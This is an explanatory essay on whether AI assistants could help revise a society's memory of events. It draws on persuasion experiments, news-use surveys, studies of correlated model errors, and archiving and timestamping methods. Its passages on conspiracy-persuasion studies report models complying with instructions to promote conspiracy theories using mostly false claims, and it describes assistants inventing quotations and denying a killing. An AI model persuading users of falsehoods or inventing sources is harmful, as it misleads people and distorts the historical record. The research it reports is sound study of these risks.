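Unlike a summary, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot can respond to whatever a particular person finds convincing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic.

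On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. More than a quarter of those who had argued with the model in the first experiment ended up below 50, the point marked "uncertain", compared with 2 percent of the others. Some theories concerned events that all participants had lived through. Belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by about 11 points, and belief in theories about Covid fell by about 12.

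These conversations moved people towards better-supported accounts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also move them the other way. In the study, 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talked with a model that argued either for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had almost the same effects. People also rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

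Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left the arguments against the theories about as effective as before. Sometimes the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to promote. But accurate claims could also mislead. Among the conversations without this restriction, belief still rose by about 11 points in those with the most accurate claims. Asked about the Almery ferry, a model could truthfully describe the wind that night and the history of ferries lost in storms without mentioning the chains.

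Newer models differed greatly in whether they would promote a conspiracy theory when instructed to. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly complied, and raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. Most of the factual claims that Grok and Gemini made were false, as were about 41 percent of Claude's. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. So the company that trains a model can largely prevent this kind of persuasion, at least when a user or another business asks for it. Such training is less of an obstacle to a company that wants its own model to mislead.

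These experiments give little support to Karell's guess about September 11. Of all the theories people discussed, the claim that the September 11 attacks were an "inside job" produced the largest gap between those who heard the case for it and those who heard the case against it. However, everyone in these experiments had chosen a theory they were unsure about. People can be persuaded even about a famous event if they are undecided about it, as many Americans seem to be about the FBI's part in the Capitol riot.

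### Events that had only just happened

The closest thing to a test on a society's recent memory is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited Americans within days of two shootings, the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed the participants who suspected a conspiracy, 472 after the first shooting and 1,042 after the second. Some argued with a version of Google's Gemini about the suspected conspiracy, others read a list of 15 verified facts, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

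In both experiments, arguing with the model about the shooting lowered belief by about seven points more than chatting about pets. The list of facts lowered it by only about one point. The arguments had this effect even though little was known about either gunman at the time. After the Trump shooting in particular, the model relied less on evidence and more on advice to wait for reliable sources.

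People gave up part of a suspicion more readily than they adopted the official account. Trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting did not clearly rise, perhaps because there was so little explanation to trust. Trust in the official explanation of Kirk's murder rose by five points compared with people who had conversations about pets, but not clearly more than among people who had read the facts.

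In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini insisted that he had not been murdered. This was presumably the same kind of error that ChatGPT made about Pope Francis. The participants had all heard about the killing that week, but someone who asks about a less famous death may have no reason to doubt such an answer.

### How long the change lasts

In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants' belief in the conspiracy theories was practically the same two months after the conversation as immediately after it. The result held up when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had gone back to their old belief.

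Political opinions were less stable. In December 2025, Rand's *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science* announced two large studies of persuasion. In one, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in several countries. More than 2,300 Americans took part in the experiment on the 2024 presidential race, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. After about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, supporters of Kamala Harris had moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. For the Harris supporters, that would be a little over one point.

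In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss more than 700 political issues with 19 AI models. Between 36 and 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

Both studies found that models persuade largely by supplying facts, or statements that look like facts. In Hackenburg's study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Lin's chatbots were told to be truthful, but those arguing for right-wing candidates still made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), write that persuasion by AI can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". This matters for recent history too, because models have much more information about some events, and some sides of them, than others.

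Changes in beliefs about conspiracies may have lasted longer than changes in support for a candidate because people were reminded of the subject less often. A voter in an election year hears something new about the candidates every day, while someone who has just dropped a theory about the moon landing may not hear it mentioned again for months. A ten-year-old disaster is probably more like the moon landing in this respect. But the lasting changes were all towards accounts with better evidence, so anyone who looked the subject up afterwards would mostly have found support for their new view. A false account would last less well among people who check, unless whoever revised it also controls what they find.

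No one has measured how long people keep believing a false account from an AI. The researchers who had promoted conspiracy theories corrected them straight after the conversation for ethical reasons, and belief then dropped below where it had started. This shows that an immediate correction works, but not what would happen to the false belief without one. Chan's one-week figures are the closest substitute, but they concern details of a video that didn't matter to the people who watched it.

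The experiments on the two shootings don't fill the gap either. One to two months later, Costello and colleagues asked participants about different events to see whether they had become less suspicious in general. Those who had argued with Gemini about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The conversations about the Kirk shooting had no such effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan.

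### From a conversation to a society's memory

The researchers chose the subject of these conversations, paid people to take part and mostly gave them nothing else to read. Outside an experiment, people have to want to ask, and Chen and Yang's students show how rare that can be. Even among paid participants, 32 people dropped out of the arguments about the Trump shooting, compared with three from the conversations about cats and dogs. Assistants have an advantage over foreign newspapers because people already use them for homework and recipes and need no special reason to ask about the past too, although someone who is sure that the FBI planned the Capitol riot may never ask about it.

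Researchers also instructed most of the models to persuade, and in Lin's experiments people knew this beforehand. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Knowing may have made people more resistant, but an assistant that is just answering a question won't spend eight minutes arguing against the user's reasons. The summaries by Shu and colleagues are closer to everyday use and had much smaller effects.

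People with more experience of AI seem harder to influence. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. In Chan's study, people with less chatbot experience accepted more false details. People may become harder to influence as they get used to assistants, but frequent users could also have differed from others to begin with.

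The use of obscure events is a less serious weakness than it looks, because the great majority of recent disasters, strikes and local scandals are obscure to almost everyone who wasn't there. Most Americans, for example, know as little about the Seattle strike as most foreigners would about the Almery ferry. The experiments are a fair model of someone first learning about such an event, but a poor guide to the memory of witnesses or of people who have argued about an event for years.

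Small effects could add up over many conversations, as Karell points out, but only if people have them often enough. Suppose that each summary moves a reader's opinion by 0.1 points, as the default summaries did, and that a third of this remains after four weeks, as in Lin's study. Someone who reads one summary every four weeks will never move more than 0.1 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.15 points, because two thirds of each change fades before the next summary. With one summary a week, about 76 percent of each change survives until the next, and the total approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.4 points. This assumes that the tenth summary has as much effect as the first, which is doubtful. Few people ask about the same event every week, so a slant that recurs across many subjects, such as strikes, protests and the police, is more likely to build up than a false claim about one event.

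A changed belief must also spread before it can become part of collective memory. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theories, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of them fell by about 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against them rose by about 22. When the models argued for the theories, the proportion willing to post in favour rose by no more than about nine points, even with the models that had changed beliefs most. Apparently, concern for their reputations made people more cautious about promoting a theory than about believing it. If they are as cautious in conversation, a false account from an assistant will spread mainly through the assistant's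 own answers to other users.

The evidence on conversations also comes largely from one group of collaborators. Rand worked on all the conspiracy experiments and both persuasion studies. Most of these recruited volunteers through online panels. He and his colleagues argue that people on such panels seldom try to please the experimenter, but the 2026 replication of the misinformation effect found that some do.

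A better test would start with people who had lived through the same event and question them twice, as Sprengholz and colleagues did with the pandemic. Researchers could record what people know and think in the weeks after a flood or a riot, randomly assign them to assistants that give different accounts of it, and question them again after a year. Researchers would not need to lie to participants, because two accurate accounts with different emphasis would be enough to show whether an assistant's version displaces people's own memories.

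## Would assistants make revision easier or harder to carry out on a large scale?

Researchers paid the people in those experiments to talk to an assistant. The effect on a whole society depends on how many people use one without being paid, and few do so for news so far. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of a survey covering 48 countries and territories, 10 percent of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. The share is 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Growth has come mainly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Britain has the lowest figure in the survey, 4 percent.

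Americans use chatbots for news somewhat more than Britons do. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 percent of American adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes and 65 percent never do. By comparison, seven in ten get news from search engines, often to check whether a story is true, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026).

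These figures understate how often people ask assistants about the past, because few would call a question about a ferry that sank in 2009 "news". *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises surveys in which 38 percent of people in six countries had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11 percent in 2024. The closest figure for history comes from a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports that 18.6 percent of the Americans and 12.7 percent of the Germans said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Few events are as well known, so the share who have asked about any particular strike or shipwreck must be far lower.

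Many more people read AI accounts without choosing to. In the United States, 77 percent of adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The Reuters Institute found that Google restricted these summaries in Britain for searches about the latest news but showed them for searches about its background. Someone who searches for last week's crane collapse in Almery would mostly get newspaper links, while someone who searches for the ferry might get an AI summary.

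Young people use assistants most. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* reports that 61 percent of Americans under 30 have used ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and over. Nearly half of American teenagers have used chatbots for school research, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). *KI-Chatbots als Alltagsbegleiter für Jugendliche* (Kaiser-Müller, 2026) reports that 94 percent of those aged 11 to 17 in Austria use chatbots for some purpose.

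### Assistants and older media

| Medium | Cost of changing the account | Time needed | Whom it reaches | Can it answer objections? | How outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | High, since every school needs new books | A year or more | Nearly every child of a certain age | Only through the teacher | Compare editions |
| Broadcasting | Moderate, since it needs a newsroom | Hours | Whoever tunes in | No | Record the programmes |
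| Search engine | Low for the company | Minutes to days | Most adults, when they look something up | No, but rival pages are a click away | Repeat a search and look for missing pages |
| Assistant | Low for the company, higher for anyone else | Minutes for an instruction, months for training text | A growing minority, plus readers of search summaries | Yes, for each user separately | Ask the same question many times, before and after |

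The difficulty depends on who wants the change. A government that doesn't control the provider has to pass a law, put pressure on the company or plant text and hope that models learn from it. The provider's owner doesn't need to do any of this. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that Elon Musk announced he would "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence.

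Assistants can answer objections, which no earlier mass medium could do. Suppose a pupil in Almery reads that a storm sank the ferry, but remembers her grandmother talking about chained exits. Her textbook can't respond, and her teacher may prefer not to. An assistant instructed to defend the storm story could reply that frightened survivors often misremember, and offer to explain how waves flood a car deck. An honest assistant could just as easily show her the coroner's findings.

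A change in an assistant's answers is hard to see because the answers vary anyway. If 80 of every 100 answers mentioned the chains last month and 60 do now, a user who asks once and gets an answer that omits them can't tell that anything has changed. An outsider could detect the difference by asking a few hundred times, but only if somebody had also done so last month.

### How many people one change could move

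A simple model shows what limits the effect. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates:

M = a × r × k

M is the share of the population whose belief about an event changes. It equals the share who ask an assistant about the event (a), times the share of answers that give the revised account (r), times the share of people given that account who adopt and keep it (k).

Suppose that 10 percent of the country asks about the ferry in a year, 90 percent of the answers blame the storm, and 8 percent of those who read such an answer come to believe it and keep believing it. Then M = 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percent of the population. Nobody has measured how long people keep a false belief they got from an assistant, so this estimate uses the typical persuasion rate of China's new politics textbooks, which is 8 percent.

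If every pupil in one year group reads a textbook that blames the storm, the same persuasion rate means that 8 percent of them believe it. A year group is only about 1 percent of the population, so the book persuades 0.08 percent of the country. It would need nine years of new pupils to persuade as many people as the assistant did in its first year. The assistant is faster because it reaches every age at once, but the textbook persuades a much larger share of the people who will be alive longest.

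Because the model multiplies its terms, raising one of them gains a reviser little if another stays small. A company can push r close to 1 with a single instruction, but it can't make people curious about a shipwreck. Suppressing mention of the sinking elsewhere works against the reviser, since people who have never heard of it don't ask about it. Search summaries could raise a even if people became no more curious about AI. If the summaries gave the same account and raised a to 30 percent, M would be about 2.2 percent.

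The people who ask may also be harder than average to convince. The Reuters Institute classes 38 percent of those who use chatbots for news as "news lovers", who follow many outlets, compared with 22 percent of everyone it surveyed. News lovers are the most likely to run into a contradictory account. But the model leaves out anyone who hears the storm story from someone who got it from an assistant.

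### What checking can catch

A careful reader might check three independent sources. If a fraction c of all sources carry the revised account, the probability that all three carry it is c³. If the government controls nearly everything and c is 0.95, that probability is 0.86, so checking would alert only about one careful reader in seven to the dispute. If c is 0.1, the probability is 0.001, and practically every careful reader would find at least one source that mentions the chains, though she would still have to decide which account to believe.

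The calculation fails if the sources copy from one another. Suppose that a proportion s of the time, all three take their account from one common origin. They then agree on the revised account with probability c, as if she had consulted only one source:

P = s × c + (1 − s) × c³

| Share of sources with the revised account | All three carry it, if independent | All three carry it, if they share an origin half the time |
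|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 12.5 percent | 31 percent |
| 95 percent | 86 percent | 90 percent |

Shared origins among sources weaken checking most when few of the sources are false. If only a tenth are false, shared origins make checking about fifty times as likely to miss the revision. They matter less when nearly all are false, because checking would be of little use even if the sources were independent.

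Three assistants from three companies look like independent sources, but they may not be. Their developers collect text from many of the same web pages, so if most pages about the ferry blame a storm, all three models learn that explanation. The assistants may also find the same press release when they look something up.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of data, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random guessing. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if different companies had made them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but asking a second one is less likely to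 expose those that remain.

Some of this agreement would occur even without shared training text, just as a trick question leads many students to the same wrong answer even when none of them copied. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection generally, and shows that the amount of "excess" agreement researchers find depends heavily on how much they expected. The objection is especially relevant to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is expected there because when something unexpected happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

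To the reader in Almery, three matching wrong answers look like confirmation, whatever made the models agree. But the remedy depends on the cause. A model trained on different pages would help if the others agree because they learned from the same pages, but not if the question is hard. The safest check is a source with a different origin, such as a survivor or a foreign newspaper from the week of the sinking.

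### One change for everyone

Assistants might make revision easier because so few companies provide them. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* describes a February 2026 survey in which 44 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot, and no more than 14 percent any other assistant. Confederate groups gained influence over southern schoolbooks once they had only one committee per state to persuade. Similarly, someone who wanted to change what American assistants tell people about an event would have to persuade about three companies.

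Readers also have less reason to look at the evidence. Makhortykh points out that a search engine sends people to other websites, while a chatbot gives them the answer directly, so they needn't open any links it provides. But in a Reuters Institute survey, 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, almost the same as the 44 percent of people who use search engines for news. These figures are self-reported, though, and chatbot users are an unusually keen group.

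Visits to the original sources are falling. Google searches sent a third less traffic to more than 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data the Reuters Institute quotes, and many in the industry blame AI summaries. If local newspapers close as a result, there will be fewer independent accounts of the next shipwreck. In the model, c would then rise without any government action.

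People use assistants this way mainly because it is convenient. In the surveys that Simon summarises, 64 percent gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21 percent said it was more reliable than other sources. Still, 75 percent of those who had asked it factual questions trusted the answers. Haner reports that 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots think they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But people notice a wrong date more easily than an omission, and slanted emphasis can change opinions even when every fact is right.

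Assistants may also favour whichever account is already most common. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), the historian Jordan Sand tested this by asking three assistants what a Japanese schoolgirl had written about the Battle of Saipan in her 1944 diary, which is not online. She had spent the war in the Japanese countryside, and wrote that she hoped to be as strong as the women who had died on the island. Gemini described her as a typist on Saipan who grew disillusioned with the war, and began her "diary" with a line from a soldier's diary that popular accounts often quote. ChatGPT invented quotations. Only DeepSeek answered that it knew of no such record.

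One diary is a very small test, but the two invented answers show how a familiar story can replace a particular witness's account without anyone intending it. Someone who wanted to revise the record could exploit this by making the storm the most common account of what happened to the ferry, without having to find and destroy what survivors wrote or said.

### Less effort to find out

Assistants could also make revision harder by making it easier to learn about censored events. The Beijing students who had free access to foreign news mostly ignored it. To learn about a censored event, they had to pick a foreign newspaper, get used to it and come across the right article. A person with an uncensored assistant can ask about the event in her own words, in the middle of doing something else, and keep asking until she understands. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42 percent of people who use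 chatbots for news said they ask follow-up questions, which was the most common use.

Translation may matter more for memory. About a third of these users said they value chatbots for translating news into their language, and about as many for compiling stories from different outlets. Someone in Almery who reads only her own language could ask a chatbot what papers in three neighbouring countries wrote about the ferry in 2009. Until recently she would have needed a translator and a good library. Governments often rely on the language barrier to keep foreign accounts out, even where they don't block anything.

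People in some places with little press freedom already use assistants to judge whether a news source is reliable. The Reuters Institute found that this ranks high among the uses of chatbots in Hong Kong and Turkey. The survey doesn't show whether the chatbots' judgments were any good, but it suggests that people who distrust their media are looking for a way to check them.

Assistants can also argue against false accounts at a scale that teachers and fact-checkers can't match. The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that assistants are almost as persuasive when they stick to accurate arguments. Someone who alters a company's assistant to revise the record also can't change copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

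All these benefits depend on having an assistant that the reviser doesn't control. People in China, for example, have the most to learn about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but few are likely to have an assistant that will give them accurate information about it. Elsewhere, people who follow the news closely use chatbots the most, though they probably need them less than anyone else.

The same assistant can also help both sides of a dispute. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), people played a game as disinformers, moderators or ordinary users, all with access to a chatbot. Moderators mainly used it to check facts. Disinformers had it write falsehoods or asked it for true information that they could alter slightly. Across all the groups, planning strategy was the most common use, at 27 percent of interactions, while 18 percent were requests for true information. If both sides become more productive,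 the side that works harder probably gains the advantage, and a ministry can pay people to do this work full-time.

### Different pasts for different users

Assistants might also leave a society with several accounts instead of one. Two people could get different histories because they use different companies' products, ask in different languages or have told their assistants different things about themselves.

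The best evidence is on differences between languages. Besides the dispute over radio, Guey and colleagues found that models named Bi Sheng, a Chinese pioneer of printing, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese than in other languages, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 15 points more often in Portuguese. But they named Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers in at least 98 percent of answers, regardless of language. So English speakers often hear only about the famous claimant, while speakers of small languages also hear about their own.

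How much the accounts differ seems to depend on the event. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), models gave nearly the same answers in every language about Ottoman rule and Romania's part in the Holocaust, where there is a strong consensus. Their answers diverged on questions tied to national pride. For example, answers in Hungarian differed from the majority on the population history of Transylvania, a region that Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War.

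*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) found less divergence. Four models scored how power shifted between state and society in the histories of France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon, first in English and then in each country's own language. The scores changed little between languages. However, the models often reasoned in English even when asked in another language, so the test probably understates the effect of language. A score also leaves out much of what a reader would notice in a written account, such as whose suffering is described first.

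Assistants can share errors about some kinds of events and give different accounts of others. If almost everything online about the ferry comes from one press release, all the assistants will probably repeat it. If there is nothing online, each may invent its own version, as Gemini and ChatGPT did with the diary. If two countries blame each other for the sinking, the answer may depend on the language of the question.

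Fragmentation would make it harder for a government to get everyone to believe in the storm, but it would still help a government that only wants to avoid blame, because people who can't agree on what happened are unlikely to demand a trial.

### What assistants change about the old conditions

Of the six conditions that affected earlier revisions, demand for the truth may be the one that assistants change most. Like West German television in 1989, an AI summary at the top of a search page reaches people who didn't go looking for it. It can give accurate information to people who would never have opened a foreign newspaper, or it can show them the ministry's version first.

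Governments still largely control which channels people can use. A government that licenses domestic assistants and keeps foreign ones out from the start gives up little of that control. But if it lets a foreign assistant become part of everyday life and then suddenly blocks it, the block could lead users to bypass the firewall, as China's block of Instagram did in 2014.

Schools no longer give a government as much of a monopoly on what young people are told, since pupils who read about the storm in class may ask an assistant about it while doing their homework. They lose that second account if the ministry also supplies the assistant, and either way they will earn exam marks for giving the textbook's answer.

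An assistant that tends to agree with its users will mostly leave their existing beliefs unchanged. This protects people who already reject a false account, as most Poles did with the Soviet story about Katyn, but it also makes partisans less likely to accept a true one. Such an assistant is more useful to a reviser who wants to keep supporters loyal than to a reviser who has to convert opponents.

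Assistants could well make things worse for living witnesses. Models learn from what people write down, so an assistant's account omits the memories of townspeople who talk about the chains only at home. A child who would once have asked her grandmother may now ask the assistant, though nobody seems to have measured whether families talk less about the past as a result. Witnesses who publish their accounts are better off, because an assistant can find and translate those accounts for people who would never have met the witnesses.

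Revision through an assistant is also faster to carry out and to reverse than revision through textbooks and monuments. A reviser doesn't have to wait for a generation to pass through school, but the next government or owner can remove an instruction as quickly as the last one added it. After such a reversal, some people would still believe what the assistant had told them in the meantime, and correcting the account would depend on whether anyone had kept the evidence.

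## Which archives and proofs of origin protect the record?

In May 2026 the US Justice Department emptied or removed thousands of web pages about the January 6 Capitol riot cases. By the end of the month Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, had put most of them back online.

### Rebuilding the deleted pages

The copies came from the Wayback Machine, a free service of the non-profit Internet Archive. Since 1996 its crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, have saved what they found. McBrien, Feinberg and Wittes (2026) explain in *The Justice Department Erases History; Lawfare Restores It* how they used Anthropic's Claude to write programs that recovered the material.

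To list what was missing, they used a program to search the Wayback Machine's index for every address saved from the relevant Justice Department and FBI sites and keep those that seemed to concern January 6. This produced 6,055 pages. Some now returned a "not found" error. Many others still loaded but were blank, so a program that looked only for errors would have missed them.

For each address, the program then fetched a copy from before May 25. It prioritized the largest version, because the Wayback Machine had also saved some of the blank pages. It recovered 5,769 pages, or 95.3 percent. Of these, 4,163 were FBI "wanted" pages, many with photographs of suspects, and 1,144 were news releases about individual defendants. Another 387 came from the department's case database, whose index had let people browse by state, charge and defendant. Lawfare built a new search page to replace that index.

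The Internet Archive had not saved the 286 missing pages between 2021 and 2025, so no one could have recovered them from the Wayback Machine in May 2026. If the crawlers had started only when journalists noticed the deletions, they would have saved thousands of blank pages and error messages.

The 95.3 percent figure somewhat overstates the recovery. It includes 37 FBI pages that were still online when Lawfare copied them, though excluding them barely changes the figure. More importantly, the list of pages came from the Wayback Machine's own index, so it omits any pages the crawlers never found. If the department deleted 500 such pages, for example, the true recovery rate was 88 percent. Nobody outside the department knows how many there were.

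Ordinary web pages fare much worse. Internet Archive's *Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* cites a Pew study in which about a quarter of pages sampled from across a decade had disappeared. The Wayback Machine had copies of roughly 15 percent of the vanished pages. That rate is a better guide to whether a local newspaper's report on the Almery ferry would survive, since crawlers are less likely to visit a small-town paper's site than the Justice Department's.

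McBrien and colleagues checked only a sample of the recovered pages by hand. But every page links to the Wayback copy it came from, so readers can check whether Lawfare reproduced it faithfully. They still have to trust that the Internet Archive's copy matches what the department originally published.

The government may have kept its own copies too. American Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for access to government documents, warned the department that the deleted releases were federal records, which the law requires it to preserve. Such copies would eventually help historians, but keeping them doesn't return the releases to public view.

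### Evidence from somewhere else

Lawfare's archive can show what the Justice Department's releases said about a defendant, but the department now calls those releases propaganda. Someone who agrees with the department will want evidence that doesn't rely on a prosecutor's summary.

The American public broadcaster NPR has an archive better suited to this. Dreisbach reports that it covers every January 6 criminal case, with charges, convictions and sentences, and includes hundreds of videos from police body cameras, Capitol surveillance cameras and other sources. NPR also published a timeline of the day and, in Dreisbach, Van Woerkom and colleagues' *Trump's airbrushed version of Jan. 6 distorts history* (2026), invited people to examine the evidence themselves. The archive stayed online after the government deleted its own pages.

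Even this archive depends partly on the government, which recorded much of the footage and still holds more that NPR is taking legal action to get. Journalists had trouble seeing such evidence from the start. *January 6, 2021*, by Russell, Tobin and Mishkin, describes an early hearing at which prosecutors relied on body-camera footage of a man spraying a police officer with bear spray. A CNN journalist could follow the hearing only by audio line and so could not see the footage. CNN took the problem to its lawyers.

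### Catching one altered sentence

Copies of a record sometimes differ. Suppose two old-looking versions of the Almery coroner's report turn up in 2026. One contains the sentence "The exits were chained", and the other "The exits were jammed", which fits the storm story. Readers could tell which was the original if the coroner had published a cryptographic hash of the report in 2009. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

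In a toy version, each letter is numbered by its place in the alphabet, from 1 for A to 26 for Z. To compute a sentence's code, we start at zero and, for each letter in order, triple the total, add the letter's number and keep only the last three digits. "The exits were chained" gives 175, and "The exits were jammed" gives 523. Anyone who knows that the 2009 code was 175 can see that the second sentence is not the original.

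This toy rule has only 1,000 possible codes, so a forger could soon defeat it by trying different wordings of the storm story until one gave 175. Real hash functions produce far longer codes. SHA-256, a common one, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, a number with 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

The coroner also has to prove when the code existed. The simplest way is to send it to a trusted company, which adds the date and signs the result. The company sees only the code, so the report can stay secret. But the ministry might later bribe or threaten the company into signing a false date.

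In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), the computer scientists Haber and Stornetta proposed timestamps that nobody could feasibly backdate, even with the timestamping company's help. In one version, the company links all the document hashes it receives into a chain, so nobody can later insert, remove or replace one without breaking the links that follow. In another, the document's hash determines which other users must sign and date it, so its author cannot choose friendly witnesses.

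*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested combining the codes in a tree. Each pair of codes produces a new code, each pair of new codes produces another, and so on until one code remains at the top. The organisers then print this top code in a newspaper. Libraries in many places keep copies of the newspaper, and a forger would have to alter all of them.

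Suppose the coroner's report goes into a tree with a photograph of the chains (code 402), the ferry's maintenance log (318) and a newspaper's front page (961). The toy rule combines two codes by multiplying the first by three, adding the second and again keeping the last three digits.

| Code | With the original report | With the altered report |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner's report | 175 | 523 |
| Report combined with photograph (402) | 927 | 971 |
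| Log combined with front page | 915 | 915 |
| Top code | **696** | **828** |

The newspaper printed 696 in 2009, so the altered report can't be the one that went into the tree. To check this, a reader needs only the report, the photograph's code, the combined code for the other two files, and the order in which to combine them. A tree with a million files would require only about 20 extra codes, because each step up the tree halves the number of codes.

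According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a firm called Surety has used this idea since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the then-current code circled in the *New York Times*.

Memories of an event may matter for eighty years, and a hash function may not stay secure that long. Bayer and colleagues explain how to renew a timestamp before anyone breaks the old hash function. The owner timestamps the document and its old certificate together, using a more secure function. The 1991 paper had suggested renewing only the certificate, which Bayer and colleagues admit was a mistake, because someone who could make two files with the same old hash could then have swapped in a different document.

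### What a timestamp leaves open

A valid timestamp shows that a document existed in exactly its current form at the stated time, as Haber and Stornetta explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*. It doesn't show that the document is true. If, on the morning after the sinking, the ferry's owner had written and timestamped a false statement blaming the storm, his timestamp would be as valid as the coroner's.

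A timestamp also doesn't show that a set of documents is complete. The ministry could publish three of the coroner's four folders, each with a valid timestamp, and leave out the one about the exits. A dishonest author could also timestamp several stories in the first week and later produce only the most convenient one. Readers could detect this only if they knew how many documents the author had registered.

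The proof also shows only that a file is at least as old as its timestamp, and the file could be much older. Bayer and colleagues point out that proving a document was made *after* a certain moment requires it to contain something nobody could have predicted before then. A photograph of the wreck with that day's newspaper in it would meet this requirement.

Nobody can reconstruct a lost file from its hash. If a fire destroyed every copy of the coroner's report, the code 175 would be useless unless another copy turned up. People could then check that copy against the code, even if it came from a hostile or anonymous source.

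Timestamps could be especially useful to witnesses who are afraid to speak. A passenger could write down what she saw, publish only the hash, and keep the text hidden until it was safe to release. Nobody could then claim she had invented her account after the government changed, though they could still say she was wrong or had lied from the start.

### Signed files and marked AI output

Content credentials are meant to show who made a file, which a hash alone doesn't do. Companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC developed a standard for them through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches a record of how and when a file was made, adds a hash of the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone edits the file without adding a new signed entry,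 the hash no longer matches the contents.

People can easily remove credentials, for example by taking a screenshot, and some websites strip them out when users upload a picture. Most photographs of recent events never had credentials because the devices that took them didn't add any, so their absence is no sign of forgery. A signature doesn't guarantee honesty either. A ministry can sign its own false report, and someone with a suitable camera can take a signed photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

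Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required companies that offer generative AI there to mark its output in a form that software can detect, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies that break the rule can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how well companies will comply.

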